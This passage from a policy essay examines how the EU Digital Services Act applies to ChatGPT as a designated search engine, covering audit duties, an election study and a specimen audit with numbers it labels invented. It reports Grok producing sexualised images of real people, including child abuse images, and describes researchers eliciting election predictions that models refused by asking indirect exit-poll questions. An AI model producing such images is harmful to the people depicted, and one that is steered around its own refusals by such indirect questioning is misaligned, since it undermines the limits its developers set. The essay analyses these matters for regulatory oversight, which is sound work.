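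A separate Commission investigation concerns Grok, after users prompted it to produce sexualised images of real people, including at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The Commission had not reached a decision as of 3 December 2026. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok, even though X had built it into the platform. She argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, and that X should have included it either way.

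Vergnolle also asks what regulators can achieve on disputed harms if they can't enforce the law over images that are plainly illegal. The comparison is fair, though the delay may be partly due to American pressure on the Commission, not just a weakness in the law. The decision could also affect audits of political framing. If the Commission rules that X can't leave Grok out of its risk reports, X would have to assess how Grok affects civic discourse through its replies and its role in ranking posts.

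## ChatGPT under the EU Digital Services Act: which audit duties carry over

The dispute over Grok arose because X built the assistant into a service that already fell under the DSA's strictest rules. With ChatGPT, the European Commission designated the assistant itself as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. Nearly every duty that applies to feeds has some equivalent for ChatGPT, but duties that rely on public posts or on an unranked version of the service lose much of their value.

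### The user count and the start date

OpenAI declared an average of 159.1 million monthly EU users, about three and a half times the 45 million threshold. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) compares this with 364 million for Google Search and 119 million for Microsoft's Bing, until then the only two services in the category. The companies supply these figures, and the Commission publishes them without vouching for the method. According to PYMNTS, OpenAI counts only people who use ChatGPT for search, so ChatGPT's total number of EU users is higher.

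The duties begin four months after notification, "by January 2027", according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Counting from 31 August, that means the end of December, the date given by PPC Land and The Brussels Times' *Stricter EU oversight targets ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under new legal powers* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*, gives the end of November, which is a month too early.

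As of early December 2026, OpenAI doesn't yet have to comply. The first services received this status in April 2023, and their first audits came out in late 2024. On that timetable, the first public audit of ChatGPT would come out in early 2028.

### Is a service that writes answers a search engine?

Article 3(j) of the DSA defines a search engine as an intermediary service that lets people search "in principle, all websites" and returns results "in any format". The words "in any format" give the Commission its best support for treating ChatGPT as a search engine, since a paragraph with links is a format. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that "in principle" also allows a search engine to leave some websites out, because even Google indexes only about 400 billion documents out of trillions of pages. They also cite a recital (a passage of the preamble that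 guides interpretation) in the EU's AI Act, which treats a chatbot that searches the web, merges the results with what it already knows and produces a single output as a way of providing a search engine.

The legal scholar Joan Barata disagrees. In Tech Policy Press' *EU weighs regulating OpenAI’s ChatGPT under the DSA*, he distinguishes tools that help people search from "the delivery of elaborated answers, even if originally based on search". He is right, and the difference is large for political framing, because an assistant words the answer itself instead of linking to what other people wrote. But this seems a better reason to add duties for assistants than to exempt them from the existing ones.

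OpenAI did not contest the label. Its spokesperson said that "ChatGPT search operates as a search service under the DSA", according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Faces Greater Regulatory Oversight by EU*.

The Commission could have called ChatGPT a platform instead. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) explains that platforms have safe harbour, meaning they are generally not liable for what their users upload. Calling ChatGPT a platform would have implied that its answers are somebody else's content. Lorente and Gardhouse do see one part of ChatGPT as a platform: the custom GPTs that paying users can build with their own instructions and publish for others. A political party could publish one to argue its case. OpenAI has released no user figures for this feature, so outsiders cannot tell whether it would pass the threshold by itself.

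### Answers without a web search

The European Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it can answer with or without searching the web. In an example from Politico that Stan relays, a request to name the candidates in a local election should fall under the DSA, but a conversation about whom to vote for may not. Lorente and Gardhouse cite a 2025 estimate that ChatGPT used search for 46% of queries, so uncertainty about what the DSA covers could affect about half of its answers.

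They would include all of them, because they think a model trained on much of the internet retrieves knowledge from its parameters roughly as a search engine uses an index. This stretches the definition a long way, since a model that answers from training doesn't search any website, and the recital they rely on describes a chatbot that searches websites.

Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) offer a better argument in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. OpenAI must assess risks from its service and from "related systems", which could include the chat function. They acknowledge that this is unsettled. The Commission designated Snapchat's social network but not its private messaging, which suggests that a designation can cover only part of a product.

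The distinction between searched and unsearched answers may matter less for framing than it seems, because the same kind of post-training shapes what the model puts first and leaves out in both. OpenAI could hardly assess the political risks of searched answers without examining those patterns. Reading the law to cover only searched answers would still cause trouble for auditors, because ChatGPT automatically determines when to search, and an answer to the same question about tariffs could be covered one day and not the next.

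### Duty by duty

| Duty | The assistant's equivalent | How much carries over |
|---|---|---|
| **Risk assessment** (Article 34) | A study of how post-training guidelines, system prompts, source selection and memory affect elections | Fully in law, but it dates quickly |
| **Independent audit** (37) | Tests of the live app, with access to prompt histories and the guidelines for people who rate answers | Fully in law, partly in practice |
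| **Parameter disclosure** (27) | The standing instructions on politics and the rules for choosing sources | Partly, and it may not bind a search engine |
| **Option without profiling** (38) | Memory-off mode or a temporary chat | Partly |
| **Advertising archive** (39) | A record of sponsored cards and the topics that triggered them | Almost fully, but it reveals little about answers |
| **Data for vetted researchers** (40(4)) | Dated prompts and model versions, search logs, anonymised conversations | Potentially fully, but untested |
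| **Access to public data** (40(12)) | Published custom GPTs | Hardly at all |

Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) predicts that the duty to assess risks before launching major new functions will be harder for AI companies to meet, because their models and features change so often. The duty is even harder to apply to prompt edits. xAI's edits in July 2025 changed many of Grok's political answers, but few people would call a new line of text a new function. A sensible trigger for a new assessment would be how much the answers change. OpenAI could run a fixed set of political questions before each release and reassess the risks if the answers changed by more than a stated amount.

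The systemic risks covered by the Act include risks to elections and to media pluralism. Vermeulen and Lemoine conclude that OpenAI should therefore examine how ChatGPT's choice of sources affects publishers' visibility. Such an assessment should catch patterns like the one in the Japanese election study, where some models relied heavily on party websites.

**Independent audit.** An auditor with inside access could rerun OpenAI's published bias test with a different grader. It could also find out what share of conversations are political, which readers need to know to interpret the company's "fewer than 0.01%" figure. But an auditor might do neither. Most auditors of feeds have checked procedures, and an auditor of ChatGPT could likewise confirm that OpenAI has a neutrality policy without reading many answers.

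**Parameter disclosure.** In a feed, a parameter can be a number, such as the weight given to replies. An assistant has no single number that sets how much it stresses crime when someone asks about immigration, because that emphasis depends on billions of learned values. Barata observes that AI companies write only some of their content policies as rules and build others in "at the technical level". The closest readable equivalents are the system prompt and the guidelines for raters. Article 27 also applies to online platforms, so OpenAI could argue that it doesn't cover ChatGPT as a search engine. PPC Land, however, assumes that ChatGPT will have to disclose its ranking parameters.

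In *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) thinks that ChatGPT's memory should count as profiling, and that letting users turn it off and use temporary chats could satisfy Article 38, which requires an option without profiling. But a temporary chat still adapts to what the user has written in it, so someone who mentions a union job may later get a different account of tariffs.

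An answer given with memory off is also a poor substitute for a chronological feed as a baseline, because turning memory off removes part of the user's influence but none of OpenAI's. It can show how much ChatGPT adapts to people, as in the Princeton audit, but not how far the answer leaned politically to begin with.

**The advertising archive.** On 24 August, OpenAI began showing advertisements on cards beneath ChatGPT's answers in 31 markets. Advertisers supply "context hints" describing the conversations they want to appear beside. Olaizola Rosenblat wants the archive to include these hints. The law refers to groups of people, so she expects OpenAI to object that the hints describe conversations instead. She asks the Commission to settle the point in guidelines.

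The archive wouldn't show whether advertising affects the answers. OpenAI says it doesn't. Testing that claim would require comparing the same model's answers to the same question with and without an advertisement beneath them.

**Researchers' access.** Article 40(4) is the most promising of these duties because a researcher could use it to request the data that the app conceals. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin research and advocacy group, is already using it to study Google's AI Overviews, the written summaries above search results. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the group is investigating whether the summaries undermine media pluralism by taking clicks away from news sites. This concerns publishers' traffic more than the summaries' framing, but the request is a useful precedent because it treats text written by a model as a possible systemic risk.

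The procedure may be slow or discouraging. PPC Land reports that Germany's regulator had received eight applications for this kind of access by the end of 2025, and that researchers withdrew six.

**Public data.** The right to collect public data covers millions of posts on X, but ChatGPT makes very little public. Users can share a conversation through a link, but Lorente and Gardhouse note that no public directory lists these links. Custom GPTs are public and searchable, and auditors could check them for partisan instructions, but they account for a small part of ChatGPT use.

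### Why an assistant is harder to sample

Researchers who want real conversations need users to donate them or OpenAI to supply them. Either way, the records can reveal people's health, work and politics, and EU data protection law gives political opinions extra protection. Volunteers may also differ from other users. Accounts invented by researchers avoid the privacy problem but lack a realistic memory of past conversations.

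Auditors can repeat each question to account for ordinary variation between answers, but the repeats stop being comparable if OpenAI changes the model during the audit. The API makes thousands of repeats affordable, though its answers can differ from the app's.

The hardest problem is that auditors have no neutral baseline for judging ChatGPT's answers. They can compare them with its earlier answers, with other assistants' answers or with what the political parties say, but each comparison measures something different.

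### Sixteen million answers

Nobody outside a company can query last month's version of its assistant, so Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) collected answers throughout the campaign for *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*. They combined 573 questions with 22 prompt variations and put the resulting 12,606 combinations to 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024. The study collected more than 16 million responses, according to MIT CSAIL's *Peering inside political AI*.

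The design separates questions whose answers should stay the same throughout a campaign from those whose answers events could reasonably change. If a model describes a candidate's reputation differently after a debate, the news may explain the change, but if answers to the stable questions also shift that day, a model update is the more likely cause.

Cen and colleagues found gradual drifts and abrupt shifts. Some matched announced updates, while others had no known explanation. The changes were often mild but persisted across many questions. This is good evidence that test results from one week can go out of date without an announcement. It doesn't show that the companies were adjusting political answers, because the researchers could not trace most changes to a cause.

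Cen and colleagues also added lines such as "I am a Democrat" to the prompts. This changed every model's answers to some degree, Gemini models' most and GPT models' least. When asked to compare the candidates' traits, models most often linked Donald Trump to words such as "divisive" and "corrupt", and Kamala Harris to "compassionate" and "honorable". All the candidates, including Joe Biden, scored about the same on "weak", despite months of news about Biden's age. Cen and colleagues suspect an explicit safeguard. Auditors could check for similar rules wherever a model gives unusually uniform results on a controversial subject.

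Another technique gets around refusals. Many models wouldn't predict the winner, so the researchers asked how all voters, and each candidate's voters, would answer an exit poll question. In a simplified version with two candidates:

implied Harris share = (all voters − Trump voters) ÷ (Harris voters − Trump voters)

If a model predicts that 50% of all voters, 80% of Harris voters and 30% of Trump voters will agree with a statement, those figures imply a Harris share of (50 − 30) ÷ (80 − 30), or 40%. The models' answers implied a Harris win on some questions and a Trump win on others. An indirect question can therefore produce an answer when a direct one doesn't, but that answer may not reflect a stable view.

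The fixed questions make one day comparable with the next but leave no room to follow up on a strange reply. The study also gave some models web search through third-party tools, so its results may differ from what people saw in the apps. The Princeton audit instead used browser extensions in volunteers' accounts, which captured the real app and the memories it had stored about them, but it ran for only four days, too short a time to detect drift.

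Neither method identifies the cause of a change, but auditors can find it by testing logged system prompts, as the Times showed by replaying Grok's old instructions. OpenAI was not among the developers that published their system prompts in 2025, so this kind of audit of ChatGPT would probably depend on the DSA.

### A specimen audit

Suppose auditors want to know whether ChatGPT changes how it frames immigration before a national election in an EU country. The numbers below are invented.

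1. Before the campaign, they settle on the question "What should I know about immigration before I vote?", with five rewordings. They count an answer as "security first" if it raises crime or border control before work, housing or asylum law.
2. Each day they ask the question repeatedly in the app, from new accounts with memory off, and save the answers and the cited pages.
3. They ask a matching question about immigration in Canada. If both sets of answers shift together, news from the campaign is an unlikely cause.
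4. Volunteers' browser extensions ask the same question with memory on and off, to show whether the result holds in ordinary accounts.

In one week, 40% of 200 answers put security first. The next week, 52% of 200 do, with a similar rise for Canada. The margin of error for the difference is:

1.96 × √(0.40 × 0.60 ÷ 200 + 0.52 × 0.48 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.097

The rise is 12 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 22. The true interval is probably wider, because answers to the same wording tend to be similar. Reliably detecting a rise of 5 points would take roughly 1,500 answers a week.

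The auditors don't yet know what changed. With data from OpenAI, they could rerun the question on each version of the model with each version of the system prompt, supplying the same web pages each time.

| | Old system prompt | New system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model** | 40% | 41% |
| **New model** | 51% | 52% |

The new prompt adds 1 point and the new model adds 11, so the auditors would next ask what changed in post-training. If all four figures had been about the same, the retrieved pages would have been the more likely cause, and newspapers or campaigns might have contributed more to the shift than OpenAI.

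Auditors can do this rerun only if the old model still runs. The DSA requires companies to keep the documents behind a risk assessment for three years, but it doesn't specify whether a retired model counts as one of those documents. Without the model, auditors could prove that the answers changed but might not be able to find out why.

Even the full audit wouldn't settle whether 52% is too high. The auditors could compare it with party manifestos or with the issues voters name in polls, but either choice would favour some parties. They could reasonably demand that OpenAI explain the change and say whether its staff had noticed it.

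### Does the EU need new rules?

The case for relying on the DSA is that its broad wording suits a technology its drafters hadn't seen. The risks it lists include those to elections, and the Commission can investigate "any related system" and impose large fines. Vermeulen and Lemoine think Article 34 could expose everything from training data to the ranking of sources to scrutiny. The Commission has already relied on that article in its preliminary finding against TikTok.

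Critics can object that coverage is narrow, since ChatGPT was the first AI assistant to be designated. A smaller assistant with a strong slant could stay below the threshold of 45 million users, and the designation presumably doesn't cover a newspaper's or a party's chatbot built on OpenAI's API. Enforcement is also slow. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) puts a typical DSA investigation at 18 to 24 months, far longer than most election campaigns. The same article warns that the Commission is a political body exposed to American trade pressure. That objection is serious, but it would apply equally to a new law that the Commission enforced.

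The EU AI Act fills only part of the gap. It gives OpenAI duties on documentation, transparency and risk management, but none of them requires political answers to be balanced. Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* notes that the DSA's duties do not correspond closely to these. The AI Act classifies systems intended to influence elections or voting as high-risk. That category may include a chatbot that a party builds to win votes, but it probably excludes a general assistant's ordinary answers about politics, because the assistant is not intended for that purpose.

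The AI Act also bans deliberately manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. A prosecutor would struggle to prove that a hidden instruction to promote one party causes such harm, because the hidden arguments in the eight-week experiment barely moved opinions.

The overlap between the two laws could also leave a gap. Another recital in the AI Act presumes that a model built into a designated search engine meets the Act's corresponding duties, because the DSA's risk rules already cover it, unless significant risks appear that the DSA misses. OpenAI could reasonably cite this recital to avoid assessing the same risk twice. It would be much less reasonable for the company to also argue that chat without search falls outside the DSA, because those chats could then escape risk assessment under both laws.

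The Commission could fix much of this without new legislation. It could state in guidelines that the chat function is a related system, and expect OpenAI to keep a dated log of prompts and model versions and to make old models available for testing after an election. Covering smaller assistants would probably take a new law, as would a legal definition of a balanced answer. Such a definition would give officials the same power over framing that makes people uneasy when companies hold it.
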